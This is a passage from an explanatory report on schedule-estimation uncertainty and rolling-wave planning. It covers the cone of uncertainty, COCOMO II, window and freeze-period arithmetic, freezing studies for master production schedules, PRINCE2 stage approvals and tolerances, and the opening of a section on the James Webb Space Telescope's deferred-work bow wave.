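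Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, found that the accuracy of the duration estimates followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio of actual to estimated duration follows a bell curve. Relative to its estimate, a project is therefore equally likely to take twice as long or half as long as the typical project, but late projects miss by more weeks.

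Suppose, with invented figures, that the typical project takes as long as estimated and about two thirds of projects finish within a factor of 1.5 of their estimates. A project estimated at 30 weeks would usually take between 20 and 45 weeks, which is up to 10 weeks early or 15 weeks late. About one project in forty would take more than 67 weeks. A manager who added the same margin on both sides of the estimate would allow too little time for delays.

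Little also found that the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout the projects. This contradicts the popular reading of the cone, in which the range shrinks as people learn more.

### Why a cone appears anyway

When Jones plotted the ratio of actual to estimated total against the share of the project completed, the largest possible underestimates shrank over time, as they do in the cone. He showed that this edge of the plot follows from arithmetic. A new estimate of the total cannot be less than the work already done, so:

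- estimate ≥ actual total × share completed
- actual total ÷ estimate ≤ 1 ÷ share completed

A project that is 25 percent complete can turn out to be at most four times as large as its current estimate. At 50 percent the limit is a factor of two, and at 80 percent it is 1.25. These limits hold even if the team learns nothing along the way. The error in the estimated total therefore has to shrink as a project proceeds, so Little's range can have stayed the same until late in the projects only if it describes the time remaining.

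A 100-week project shows how both patterns can be true at once. Suppose that the team's estimate of the remaining time is always uncertain by 50 percent, and that its best estimate of the total stays at 100 weeks:

| Weeks elapsed | Estimated weeks remaining | Range for remaining weeks | Range for total weeks | Uncertainty of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50–150 | 50–150 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 40–120 | 60–140 | 40% |
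| 50 | 50 | 25–75 | 75–125 | 25% |
| 80 | 20 | 10–30 | 90–110 | 10% |
| 95 | 5 | 2.5–7.5 | 97.5–102.5 | 2.5% |

The uncertainty of the total is the uncertainty of the remaining work multiplied by the share that remains, so when the project is 80 percent complete, it is 50 percent × 0.2, or 10 percent. It shrinks even if the team gets no better at estimating, because less work is left to estimate and the team already knows how long the first 80 weeks took.

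Bossavit gives an extreme example, the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*, which was due "next year" for 15 years in a row. After ten years, the implied forecast for the total would have been 11 years, a moderate underestimate of the actual total of about 15. The error in the remaining time would have been proportionally much larger, since the developers would have expected to need one more year when they needed about five.

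Whatever its cause, the narrowing helps a sponsor who wants to know whether the total budget will be enough. But a manager about to plan the next 20 weeks needs a good estimate of those weeks, and having completed 80 others does not provide one.

### The best-case defense

According to Bossavit, McConnell responded to the controversy over Little's article by insisting that the cone represented a best case. McConnell takes the same position in the 2010 paper, where he argues that skilled estimators on a well-controlled project can match the accuracy in the cone but not consistently beat it. If a project's requirements are never settled, the uncertainty persists to the end, and he calls this a cloud.

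This changes what the diagram means. Boehm intended a range that would contain 80 percent of estimates, while McConnell describes a limit on how accurate anyone can be. It also makes the cone harder to test. If improving estimates confirm the cone, and a lack of improvement is put down to poor control, no set of records could contradict it. McConnell's paper does not report a fair test, which would sort projects by how well their managers controlled them before anyone knew the results, and then compare the errors in their estimates of the time remaining.

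He could reasonably object that the Landmark figures are not skilled estimates. A date in a status report may be a target, or the latest date a manager is willing to admit to. Jones notes that managers have reasons to put off reporting a delay, and that the data do not show whether they rethought the plan each time or just added a percentage. However, companies make commitments using dates like these. Managers who add detail to a rolling-wave plan face the same pressures, so their estimates in practice may resemble Landmark's more than the cone.

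The sample is also limited because it comes from one company and leaves out cancelled projects, some of which probably had very poor estimates. This omission could matter, since 15 to 23 percent of software projects were cancelled in the Standish Group surveys that Boehm and Valerdi cite. The results are good evidence that uncertainty about the remaining work does not always fall, but they cannot show how often it does.

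### Later work at the University of Southern California

Boehm continued this research at the University of Southern California, where he and his colleagues developed COCOMO II, a model for estimating the effort and schedule of software projects. The basic formula is:

effort in person-months = A × size^B × effort multipliers

A adjusts the model to past projects, B accounts for effort growing faster or slower than project size, and the multipliers cover factors that affect the whole system. Boehm and Valerdi report that, for the 161 projects used to calibrate the model, its effort estimates were within 30 percent of the actual figures 75 percent of the time, and its schedule estimates 64 percent of the time. Calibrating the model to local data raised these shares to 80 and 75 percent.

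This accuracy is much better than a factor of four, but it does not show how accurately a team can estimate at the initial concept. The researchers tested the model on the same projects they had used to calibrate it. The model also needs the program's size, which Boehm and Valerdi acknowledge is hard to estimate early. If B were 1.1 and the program turned out twice as large as expected, the effort would be about 2.1 times the estimate, even if everything else in the formula were correct.

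Estimation errors rose whenever developers adopted a new way of working, such as assembling software from reusable components, and researchers had to revise their models. In the 1980s, the researchers had expected errors to keep falling as the field matured. A company's past projects may therefore be a poor guide to estimating the later parts of a long program if the company changes its methods along the way.

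Aroonvatanaporn, Sinthop and Boehm dealt with changes within a single project in *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010). They observed that teams do little to correct their estimates after making them. Their framework measures the code a team has written so far and uses COCOMO II to recalculate the effort needed to finish. According to the university's report on the framework, *Reducing Estimation Uncertainty with Continuous Assessment*, the designers wanted these checks to be routine and partly automatic. Under this approach, a team has to work to improve its estimates, which is close to McConnell's view and does not conflict with Little's data.

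Boehm also described a "late cone of uncertainty", according to a presentation by the Boehm Center for Systems and Software Engineering (2024), in which changing priorities add new uncertainty late in a project, after the initial uncertainty has declined. For example, if the customer changed the satellite's orbit in month 8, the manager's estimate for fitting the battery could become less reliable than it had been in month 5.

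### Whether estimators learn from feedback

In each new wave of planning, the manager can compare the previous estimates with the results. This could improve later estimates even if the passage of time alone does not. Testing whether the comparison helps requires many estimates, because one result cannot prove a probability wrong. A column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain, which may be good whether or not it rains.

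Gruschke and Jørgensen studied five student programmers and ten professionals. For each task, the participants estimated the effort and gave the probability that the actual effort would fall within ranges such as 90 to 110 percent of the estimate. They then did the task and immediately saw how far off they had been. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting the share of ranges that contained the actual effort from the average stated confidence. Someone who was 50 percent confident on average but right only 30 percent of the time would be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

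Most participants were overconfident at first and remained so despite the feedback. Those who improved used an explicit method for judging uncertainty instead of relying on intuition, but a method was not always enough. The students' effort estimates did not become more accurate either. In the researchers' earlier work, project leaders who were 90 percent sure of a range were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time.

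Fifteen people are too few to show how common this is, but the conditions were unusually good for learning because the tasks were small and similar and the results were immediate. The battery manager would wait months for feedback and then use lessons from cell testing to plan vibration tests. Regular replanning will probably not correct overconfidence unless the manager also records past errors and uses them to set the next range.

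### When postponing detail is justified

Even if Little is right and estimates never improve, it makes sense to plan distant work coarsely, because errors in earlier tasks accumulate in the start dates of later ones. In a chain of four-week tasks that each typically take two weeks more or less than planned, the second task might start two weeks early or late. The eleventh has ten tasks before it, so if all their errors went in the same direction, its start would be off by 20 weeks. If the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, the typical error would still be about six weeks (2 × √10), longer than the task itself. There is little point in reserving a test chamber for a particular week that far ahead.

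This argument applies mainly to dates. A manager may be able to list the eleventh task's steps on the first day just as well as in month 9, and doing so could reveal that its budget is too small. Waiting improves the estimate only if the work done in the meantime answers a question about the task. In the battery account, the cell tests showed that the cells swelled when hot, which planning in month 1 could not have revealed.

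The benefit of waiting therefore varies by field. Gruschke and Jørgensen cite a model that estimated the cost of buildings in Hong Kong from floor area and height alone, with a maximum error below 7 percent across 30 buildings. Similar models for software had an average error of 44 percent. Builders know the main causes of cost early, which supports Githens's warning against using rolling-wave planning for construction.

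The cone is also a poor argument for postponing decisions, because making decisions is what narrows it. McConnell accepts that a team can define its requirements at the start of each short cycle and, within days, reduce the range for that cycle from a factor of 4 to 1.6. But the team can then no longer predict what it will deliver several cycles later, or at what cost. He describes a compromise in which the team defines most requirements and the user interface in the first 30 percent of the schedule, then builds the software in short cycles. This reduces the uncertainty to about 25 percent in either direction.

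Early decisions can also determine the cost of work that nobody has planned in detail. According to the Boehm Center's presentation, 75 percent of a system's cost is determined early in its life, though the slide gives no source. For instance, the choice of battery cell in month 2 could determine how much cooling and support the flight battery needs in month 10. The manager can leave the fitting tasks unlisted, but should still estimate how each type of cell would affect the $350,000 set aside for them.

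Neither the cone nor the Landmark data shows how many months of work a team should plan in detail. Both concern estimates for whole projects or for all the work remaining, while planning in waves requires comparing estimates for tasks due next month with estimates for tasks due next year. A program could make this comparison by recording each planning package's estimate when the manager created it, its new estimate when the manager converted it, and its actual cost. If the second estimates were no closer to the actual costs than the first, waiting would not have made estimates more accurate, although it might still have saved the work of revising detailed plans.

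## How programs choose how far ahead to plan in detail

A factory building its fiftieth identical satellite can list next year's tasks much more easily than a team designing its first one. The factory can therefore plan further ahead in detail without redoing much of the plan.

The Pentagon's 1967 criteria provided for planning packages, but according to Humphreys & Associates' *Rolling Wave Planning for Earned Value Management Systems*, the government at first expected contractors to plan the whole program in detail. This might have been reasonable for a year of development work, but it probably wasted a great deal of time on a shipbuilding program lasting 10 to 12 years. The government eventually accepted rough plans for later work, but it did not want contractors to add detail whenever they liked. It expected each contractor to state how far ahead it would plan in detail and how often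 it would extend the detailed plan, so that a team never reached the end of it.

### A production program and a development program

One example from Humphreys & Associates is a production program with a nine-month window for detailed planning, which it reviews every quarter. At each review, six months of detailed plans remain. The manager checks that they still make sense and adds detail for the three months that have just entered the window. The manager can change five of the six remaining months, because the first is in the freeze period. If the freeze covered the current month and the next, the manager could change four.

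The second is a development program, where requirements and designs change more often. Its window is four months, and it holds a review every one or two months.

Over three years, the production program would hold about 12 reviews and the development program between 18 and 36. The development managers spend more time in reviews but discard fewer plans. In the production program, a quarter's work enters the detailed plan six months before it starts, which is safe only if little is likely to change in that time.

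The freeze period also varies with the work. The consultancy says that each contractor sets its own, and that a software project usually has a shorter window and freeze than a project to build many copies of a fighter jet. It also argues that a longer freeze has the benefit of making managers look further ahead.

### GAO's advice

According to GAO, programs usually plan six months to a year ahead in detail, with activities of four to eight weeks each. Detailed work is often difficult to forecast clearly beyond 9 to 12 months, and some programs plan only two or three months in detail. The right length depends on the program's size, phase, scope, risk and complexity, so a program may need a different window after it moves from design to production.

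GAO advises teams to schedule work in detail as soon as they understand it well, even if it falls beyond the window. For example, the satellite company may know every step of the launch site's safety paperwork two years in advance.

The battery account shows why GAO wants managers to break up critical or risky packages early. If the launch date depends on fitting the flight battery, the manager needs to know the order of the steps inside that planning package. A manager who breaks it up in month 3 might learn that the final test needs a chamber that another department has booked for month 12, and would still have time to find another one.

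This advice can conflict with GAO's warning against detailing ill-defined work too soon, because the riskiest packages are often the least defined. A reasonable compromise is to divide such a package into five or six steps, each with a duration and links to other work, and leave the monthly budgets and progress measures until later. The steps will probably change, but revising them takes little effort.

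GAO also recommends ending each wave at a design review, a test or another major milestone rather than after an arbitrary period such as six months. It distinguishes rolling-wave planning, which a program repeats at regular intervals, from "block planning", which adds detail up to a specific stage of the project. The distinction is not very sharp in practice, because a program that ends its waves at milestones is doing something close to block planning.

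### The shortest workable window

Neither GAO nor Humphreys & Associates offers a formula for how the window, the review interval and the freeze period should fit together, but simple arithmetic gives a minimum. Let W be the length of the window, R the time between reviews, and F the freeze period, all in months. Right after a review, the team has W months of detailed work ahead of it, and just before the next review it has W − R months left.

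Because managers cannot ordinarily convert planning packages inside the freeze period, the next F months must already be in detail:

W − R ≥ F

The table applies this to several programs, assuming that the freeze covers the current month and the next:

| Program | W | R | Detail left before a review | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, reviewed quarterly | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | Passes, with four months to spare |
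| Development, reviewed monthly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Passes, with one month to spare |
| Development, reviewed every two months | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Just passes |
| Three-month plan, reviewed quarterly | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Fails |

The last program plans one quarter at a time and replans when the quarter ends. This leaves its team with no detailed work on the day of the review, when the next two months are already frozen as planning packages.

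Githens recommends this kind of plan, in which the team details one three-month horizon at a time. His procedure has no freeze period, so F is zero and the plan barely passes if the team replans on schedule. A defense contractor that copied his three-month horizons without changing its freeze rule would have problems at the first review.

The condition also limits the short windows that GAO mentions. With a two-month freeze, a three-month window works only if the program reviews it every month. A two-month window cannot work, because the interval between reviews, R, would have to be zero. A program that can plan in detail only two months ahead therefore needs a shorter freeze.

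These results assume that each review happens on the first day of a month, when the freeze already covers that month and the next. A manager who finishes the review a few days earlier, before the freeze moves forward, needs one less month of detail. In the same reply to a reader, Humphreys & Associates explain that in May, with May and June frozen, the manager has until the end of May to plan July. The three-month plan still fails because it has no detail left for June.

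### Adding a supplier's lead time

A window that is long enough for the freeze can still be too short for purchasing. Suppose the battery cells take five months to arrive. Each monthly review in the development program adds detail for a month that starts three months later. If that detail shows the team will need more cells that month, the order is already two months late.

If S is the supplier's lead time, the condition becomes:

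W − R ≥ the larger of F and S

The manager uses the larger number rather than the sum because both periods start from the review date. The production program has six months left before each review, so it can handle a lead time of five months but not seven. The development program would need a window of six months instead of four.

If only one part has a long lead time, lengthening the window for the whole program would make the team plan two more months of uncertain design work in detail just to order some cells. It would usually be better to take the purchase out of its planning package and plan it separately, as GAO's advice on risky packages suggests. The team may still have to choose the cells before it has finished the design that uses them.

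Researchers have published a condition of the same form for factories, which face the same problem. In *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling*, Lin, Krajewski and colleagues (1994) require a schedule to cover at least the replanning interval plus the longer of the frozen interval and the product's cumulative lead time. The cumulative lead time is how long the longest chain of steps takes, from buying materials to finishing the product. It includes manufacturing time because a factory's master schedule lists only finished products. A project schedule lists assembly as a separate task, so the project manager needs to add only the supplier's time.

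### The 1987 freezing experiment

A master production schedule shows how many finished products a factory will make in each period. Many factories plan several periods ahead, carry out the first part of the plan, and then replan with newer orders and forecasts. Each change to the schedule also changes the orders for parts, and sometimes for their components. Freezing the earliest periods of the schedule prevents these changes, but the factory may then have to store products it made before they were needed.

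In *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) used simulations to measure this cost. They varied how far ahead the factory planned, how much of the schedule it froze, and whether it measured the frozen part in periods or in production orders. Lin and colleagues report that the experiment used three levels of demand variation, with standard deviations of about 14, 22 and 43 percent of average demand.

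Freezing up to 50 percent of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs under a wide range of conditions. A factory that planned 12 weeks ahead could therefore fix the first six weeks at little extra cost. Freezing a number of orders gave better results than freezing a number of periods. This may be because one order often covers several weeks of demand, so a cutoff by date can fall partway through those weeks.

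An important limitation of the experiment is that the simulated planners knew demand in advance, although it varied from period to period. Zhao and Lee (1993) simulated a company that made two products for stock and lost the sale whenever it ran out. When the company knew future demand, freezing the entire horizon was the best choice. When demand was uncertain, freezing more of the schedule made it more stable but often raised costs and left more customers without the product. The 50 percent result is therefore probably too optimistic for a program that uses rolling-wave planning to deal with uncertain future work.

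Other studies suggest that the cost of changing a plan matters more than how uncertain it is. Lin and colleagues used a mathematical cost model of a factory making one product. If changes were expensive, the factory did best by freezing its schedule for at least the product's cumulative lead time, and if they were cheap, by freezing as little of it as possible. Larger forecast errors had almost no effect on the best freeze period because they increased two costs with opposing effects. The factory needed more spare stock to get through a frozen period, which favored a shorter freeze, but it also made bigger changes to the unfrozen part of the schedule, which favored a longer one.

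Kadipasaoglu and Sridharan (1995), in *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty*, compared freezing the schedule with two other ways of stabilizing it, one of which was to keep extra finished stock. Freezing reduced both instability and cost the most when it covered the cumulative lead time. This result is more favorable to freezing than Zhao and Lee's, so the benefit of freezing seems to depend on details of the factory, such as whether customers wait when a product is out of stock.

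*Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) simulated a factory that benefited from keeping production quantities flexible when it had spare capacity, but needed to fix them for longer as it approached full capacity. A satellite program could similarly need to fix its test schedule for longer if several departments share a test chamber, since a change by one would disrupt the others.

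Planning further ahead does not always help. *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules* presents a simple model in which costs keep falling as the horizon gets longer. Zhao and Lee found the same advantage when the company knew future demand. When demand was uncertain, however, a horizon of four ordering cycles gave lower costs, a more stable schedule and better service than a horizon of eight. The longer plan contained more wrong forecasts, and the company had acted on some of them.

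These percentages do not carry over directly to a defense contract, because a defense contractor's freeze fixes only the baseline and the team can still reschedule its work. A factory's freeze fixes the work itself, so the factory makes the planned products even if demand falls. The factory studies are more useful as a guide to commitments that are costly to reverse, such as supplier orders and test chamber bookings.

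### Calendar windows and milestone windows

A calendar window always extends the same number of months ahead. In an example from GAO's *Continue EVM until the Program is Complete*, a program keeps six months of work planned in detail and converts the nearest planning packages every month. This is easy to administer because every department knows when its next review is due, and a computer can check whether any work in the next six months is still in a planning package.

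GAO nevertheless warns that planning by calendar dates may give too little detail. In the battery account, for example, a six-month window starting on the first day of the contract would end partway through the work on the charging electronics. The manager would have detailed plans for assembling the trial battery but not for finishing the electronics or for the tests in month 8, so they could not tell whether the tests were likely to finish on time. A window running to the end of the tests would cover the whole sequence.

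Teams also often learn the most at milestones. If the battery's design review is at the end of month 4, a plan for building the battery will be more reliable after the review than before it.

But a team that plans only as far as the review, and waits until it is over to plan the next wave, has the same problem as the quarterly plan that failed. W equals R, so the team has no detailed work left when it reaches the milestone. With a two-month freeze, it needs to plan month 5 by the end of month 3 and month 6 by the end of month 4, before it knows the result of the review. The manager can limit the risk by filling those months with work that any likely design would need, such as preparing the test equipment. Githens says that most of the typical mistakes in rolling-wave planning come from handling the transition between phases poorly.

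Milestones also slip. If the design review moves from month 4 to month 7, a program that replans only at milestones will replan three months late, when the delay has made its old plan least useful. A calendar review would still happen on time. Departments also reach their milestones at different times, so letting each department replan at its own milestones would make their schedules harder to keep consistent.

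A program can combine the two by holding its reviews on fixed dates and extending the detail each time to the first major milestone at least R + F months away. If the battery team has a review every two months and a two-month freeze, the minimum is four months:

| Review at the start of | Detail must reach the end of | First milestone at or after that | Months of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 4 | Design review, month 4 | 4 |
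| Month 3 | Month 6 | End of trial battery tests, month 8 | 6 |
| Month 5 | Month 8 | End of trial battery tests, month 8 | 4 |
| Month 7 | Month 10 | Flight battery fitted, month 12 | 6 |

The window varies between four and six months, but it never ends partway through a sequence of work or falls below the minimum. The manager converts the whole $450,000 planning package in month 3, before the freeze reaches month 5. The design review may then make some of the new plan obsolete, but at the start of month 5 the manager can still revise the months outside the freeze.

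Planning in detail up to the next milestone works less well when milestones are far apart. If the next one were 14 months away, the team would have to plan further ahead than GAO thinks most programs can clearly foresee. The team could instead plan up to an intermediate event, such as the delivery of a major part, or plan a fixed period ahead.

### The missing evidence

Neither GAO nor Humphreys & Associates cites data showing that programs using their recommended planning windows finish closer to budget or on time. The industry's main handbook on the subject, NDIA's *Planning & Scheduling Excellence Guide* (2022), draws on experienced government and industry professionals. Their agreement is some evidence, since they have seen many schedules fail, but most worked under similar rules and may never have seen a very different window tried.

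Programs choose shorter windows when their work is volatile, so programs with four-month windows would probably have larger overruns than programs with nine-month windows even if the shorter window had helped them. Comparing similar control accounts within one program would be fairer than comparing programs, as long as the program assigned the windows and did not let each manager choose. Researchers would have to count how often managers rewrote detailed plans before the work began, how often teams started work without a detailed plan, and how many hours the reviews took. Long windows should lead to more rewriting, and short ones to more unplanned starts and review hours. Researchers would need all three figures to find the length with the lowest total cost.

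## PRINCE2 and the approval of one stage at a time

In PRINCE2, a project management method that began in the British government, a project board approves a detailed plan for the next stage of work, and that approval is also the permission to carry on. A defense contractor, by contrast, can extend its detailed plan without anyone having to decide again whether the program should continue.

The name is short for Projects in Controlled Environments. The government developed the method as its standard for information systems projects, and organizations in many countries now use it for other work too. PeopleCert, a professional examinations company, acquired the method in 2021 and released the current seventh edition in September 2023, according to Knowledge Train's *PRINCE2 7th Edition*.

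Tomos Jones's *Planning Horizon in Project Management* (2026) gives the example of a two-year software project. At the start, the team writes a project plan covering both years, with the main products, expected costs and milestones. It writes a detailed stage plan for only the first three months, when it will design and prototype the user interface. Each **management stage** is a part of the project that the board authorizes as a unit, and it is also the period that the team plans in detail.

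### Who decides what

Say a city council is spending £1.2 million over two years on new software for managing repairs to public housing. Four levels of management share the decisions:

| Level | In the example | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Business | The council's senior management | Sets limits for the whole project |
| Directing | Project board | Approves the project plan and each stage plan, and sets limits for each stage |
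| Managing | Project manager | Runs the stage and sets limits for each work package |
| Delivering | Team managers | Produce the work |

The board must represent the business that pays for the project, the people who will use the result, and the suppliers. Its executive answers for the project's success and cannot also be the project manager. A PRINCE2 work package is work that the project manager assigns to a team. Unlike a work package in earned value management, it can be far in the future.

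### What happens at a stage boundary

The council's first stage produces the project plan and business case and costs £50,000. The second has a budget of £150,000 and ends with a prototype that housing staff have tried out. Near the end of the second stage, the manager prepares a plan for the third, in which the team will build the part of the system that takes repair requests. The plan sets out the products, the schedule and a budget of £200,000. Preparing it early avoids the gap left when a team plans only as far as a milestone, but the manager may not have the last test results yet.

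Detailed planning can also reveal work that the project plan left out. If tenants need to send photographs of the damage and nobody had allowed for this, the manager cannot simply add it to the stage plan. According to the official manual, as quoted in the answers to PeopleCert's *The PRINCE2 Foundation Examination Sample Paper 1* (2023), such changes to approved project documents go through a separate procedure for issues. The board decides on them unless it has delegated the authority, and it can set aside a change budget to pay for them. This budget resembles management reserve, but it can also pay for new requests from users, which a defense contractor's reserve cannot.

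The manager then updates the project plan and the business case, which sets out why the project is worth its cost. The update covers what the team has delivered and spent, any benefits so far, and new forecasts. If the prototype trials suggest that housing staff will save less time than the council hoped, the manager lowers the forecast benefits.

Finally, the manager writes an end stage report, which summarizes the stage and the state of the project so that the board can decide what to do next. The board can continue the project, have it replanned, or cancel it, according to *What is a ‘controlled project environment’, how does PRINCE2 provide it* (2023), an article by Axelos, the PeopleCert subsidiary that publishes guidance on the method. If the board continues the project, it authorizes only the third stage. The fourth stays in outline in the project plan until the next boundary.

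The board decides whether to cancel the project. It might cancel if the national government offered every council a free repairs system, because the business case would no longer be valid. The manager would still have to close the project in an orderly way, which could mean extra work, such as handing over the usable parts of the prototype and recommending what to do about open problems.

### Tolerances

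Between stage boundaries, the board leaves daily management to the project manager and receives regular progress reports. How much the manager can decide alone depends on the **tolerances**. Government Project Delivery's *Glossary* defines a tolerance as the agreed deviation above and below a plan's baseline that does not need to be escalated to the next level of management. The seventh edition of PRINCE2 applies tolerances to time, cost, quality, scope, benefits, risk and sustainability.

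The third stage of the council's project has a cost tolerance of 10 percent, so its final cost can be anywhere between £180,000 and £220,000. The council has also set a tolerance of 5 percent, or £60,000, for the whole project. This gives three levels of decision:

| Forecast cost | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Stage between £180,000 and £220,000 | Project manager |
| Stage outside that range, but project within £60,000 of its budget | Project board |
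| Project more than £60,000 over or under its budget | The council's senior management |

A month into the stage, a team manager reports that connecting the new software to the council's tenant records will cost £12,000 more than planned, which raises the stage forecast to £212,000. The project manager can accept the extra cost, or rearrange other work to reduce it, without asking anyone. PeopleCert's *PRINCE2 7 Practitioner Sample Paper 2* explains that a manager who can resolve an issue within the stage tolerances does not need to send an exception report. The next progress report to the board would show the new forecast.

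A project can exceed its tolerance even if every stage stays within its own. If every stage of the council's project finished 10 percent over budget, no stage would exceed its tolerance, but the project would cost £1.32 million, £60,000 above its upper limit. The manager therefore has to check the forecasts for both the stage and the project, and the board may want to give some stages less tolerance than others. In the sample paper's scenario, all of the project's time tolerance goes to the third stage.

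### The £230,000 forecast

Halfway through the stage, the team has completed half the work and spent £115,000 instead of the planned £100,000. At this rate the stage will cost £230,000. The forecast is 15 percent over budget and £10,000 above the upper limit, so the manager has to tell the board.

The manager must report the problem because of the forecast, even though the stage has spent little more than half its budget. The board can still influence the remaining £115,000. If the manager waited until spending reached £220,000, the board could influence only £10,000.

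The manager sends the board an **exception report**, which explains what will happen to the project and the council if nobody corrects the deviation, and recommends one of the available options. In this case, the options might be:

- Raise the stage budget to £230,000 and finish everything in the plan.
- Postpone the feature for sending photographs, which would save £15,000 and bring the forecast down to £215,000.
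- Stop the project.

The manager could postpone the photographs without the board's approval only if the scope tolerance allowed it. Having several tolerances makes an overrun harder to hide, because a manager who saves money by delivering less or skipping tests is likely to breach the scope or quality tolerance.

If the board decides to deal with the problem within the stage, it can ask for an **exception plan**, which sets out how the team will carry out the board's decision. Once the board approves it, the exception plan replaces the current stage plan. If the whole project is off course, an exception plan can replace the project plan. Project Management Basics, a website that describes the 2009 edition, lists other responses: removing the cause, accepting the deviation and adjusting the tolerance, asking for more time, or rejecting the manager's recommendation.

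An extra £30,000 would bring the project's forecast to £1.23 million, which is within its tolerance, so the board can approve the increase. But the manager should also ask whether the cause of the overrun will affect later stages. If the remaining £800,000 of work also went 15 percent over budget, the forecast would rise by another £120,000 to £1.35 million. The board would then have to refer the decision to the council's senior management.

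The arrangement depends on honest forecasts. A manager who expected to spend £230,000 but reported £219,000 would not have to send an exception report, and could hope that the final cost matched the lower figure. An honest manager may also forecast too low a cost through overconfidence. Rose (2023), a co-author of the seventh edition, says that people on training courses often found the exception procedure difficult. The new edition moved it into the chapter on progress to make it easier to follow.

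A board can use earned value figures to check a manager's forecast. The team's cost performance index is £100,000 divided by £115,000, or 0.87. A stage with a 10 percent tolerance will exceed its limit if its index stays below 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A board that received the index every month could ask why a manager with an index of 0.87 was still forecasting £219,000.

### Compared with a defense baseline

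Both approaches start with a plan for the whole project and add detail later. The board approves the project plan and its total cost at the end of the first stage, much as the government and a defense contractor agree on a baseline early in a contract. The approaches differ in whether the early approval also covers the later work.

| | Defense contract with earned value | PRINCE2 project |
|---|---|---|
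| Total budget | In the baseline from the start | In the project plan from the start |
| Permission to begin later work | Comes from the contractor's own managers | Comes from the board, one stage at a time |
| New detail within existing totals | The contractor approves it | The board approves it in the next stage plan |
| Same work costs more | Budget stays, forecast rises | Manager decides within tolerance, and the board decides beyond it |
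| Whether to continue | Not part of routine replanning | Part of every stage boundary |

The battery manager did not need the customer's approval to divide a $450,000 planning package into three work packages, because this was internal replanning. A council manager who adds the same kind of detail has to put it in a stage plan and wait for the board's decision. This gives the council regular chances to stop or change the project, but it takes more of the board's time, and a late decision can leave the team without authorized work.

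The two systems also treat overruns differently. The battery's $50,000 assembly overrun stayed in the monthly figures as a variance. If the council's board approves an exception plan for £230,000 and the stage costs exactly that, the stage finishes on plan, and someone who looked only at the current plan would not see the overrun. It would still be in the records, because PeopleCert expects organizations to keep superseded versions of their plans. At the end of the project, the manager compares the results with both the original documents and the approved changes.

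### The number of stages

Organizations can choose the number and length of stages. A PRINCE2 project needs at least two stages, one to prepare the project and one to deliver it. Two may be enough for a simple project with a few familiar products. PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by stages*, a page on a training site, notes that more stages give the board more control but also more work.

Because the project is divided into shorter stages, the third decision by the council's board covers £200,000 plus a tolerance of £20,000. If there were only two stages, the board would authorize £1.15 million in a single decision after spending £50,000 on preparation. Shorter stages put less money at risk each time, but each one needs its own plan, report and decision.

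The planning horizon also limits the length of a stage. Jones puts this horizon at a few weeks for some projects and several months for larger or more complex ones. If the council's team can plan reliably only four months ahead, the board would have to approve a detailed plan for a nine-month stage in which the last five months were guesswork.

### Whether boards stop projects

Axelos presents the end-of-stage review as an important way for senior managers to control a project, but its article does not report how often boards cancel or replan projects. The cancellation rates that Boehm and Valerdi cite cover software projects in general, so they do not show whether a stage boundary prompted the cancellations.

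Even with good records, a low cancellation rate would be hard to interpret, because continuing is often the right choice for a disappointing project. Suppose the council has spent £430,000 by the end of the third stage and expects to spend another £800,000. Leaving aside the cost of closing the project early, its decision depends on the benefits it still expects:

| Forecast benefits | Gain or loss from finishing | Result for the whole project |
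|---|---|---|
| £1.5 million | +£700,000 | +£270,000 |
| £1 million | +£200,000 | −£230,000 |
| £700,000 | −£100,000 | −£530,000 |

In the second row, the council would regret having started but should still finish, because stopping would lose the £430,000 already spent, while finishing would reduce the loss to £230,000. The board should stop only in the third row. By the last stage, when perhaps £100,000 remains to be spent, even a small benefit would justify finishing. A careful board would therefore approve almost every late stage, which would make its decisions hard to distinguish from those of a board that never read the reports.

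Approval can become a formality because the project manager writes the end stage report, the updated business case and the next stage plan, and usually has a personal interest in continuing. Some board members may have one too, since the suppliers earn money from the next stage. PeopleCert lists optimism bias and groupthink, in which people value agreement above reaching the right decision, among the biases that can affect judgments of risk.

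People close to the method have made related complaints about its paperwork. Axelos' *PRINCE2 7* (2023) acknowledges that preparing a planning document can become a substitute for talking to the people affected. Rose writes that progress reporting has often been a periodic "ritual". Neither complaint is about approvals, but a board that gets its information from such documents may have little basis for refusing a stage.

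PRINCE2's main safeguard is project assurance, in which board members check the project on behalf of the business, users and suppliers. They can delegate the checking, but not to the project manager or the team. In the council's project, a finance officer from outside the team could recalculate the benefits before each stage boundary. This would help only if the officer had enough time and the board was willing to listen.

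Commitments that outlast a stage can also take away the board's choice. If the manager signs a £300,000 hosting contract in the third stage and the council cannot cancel it, stopping at the next boundary saves only £500,000 of the remaining £800,000. Because the forecast benefits of £700,000 exceed that saving, the council should now finish a project that it should have stopped before the manager signed the contract.

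## The James Webb Space Telescope and the bow wave of deferred work

When a project gets its funding one year at a time, its manager can stay within each year's limit by moving unfinished work into the next. Yearly spending then looks acceptable, but the total cost rises and the finish date slips. Project managers call the growing amount of postponed work a **bow wave**, after the water a ship pushes ahead of itself. By 2010, a large bow wave had built up in NASA's project to build the James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory designed to succeed the Hubble Space Telescope.

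### A budget with too little reserve

The telescope went through its Confirmation Review in July 2008. This is where NASA decides whether a project can move from preliminary design to building the hardware, and commits to a total cost and a launch date. Two years later costs were still rising, and Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for an outside investigation. The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) praised the engineering and blamed the rising costs on the budget and NASA's management of the project.

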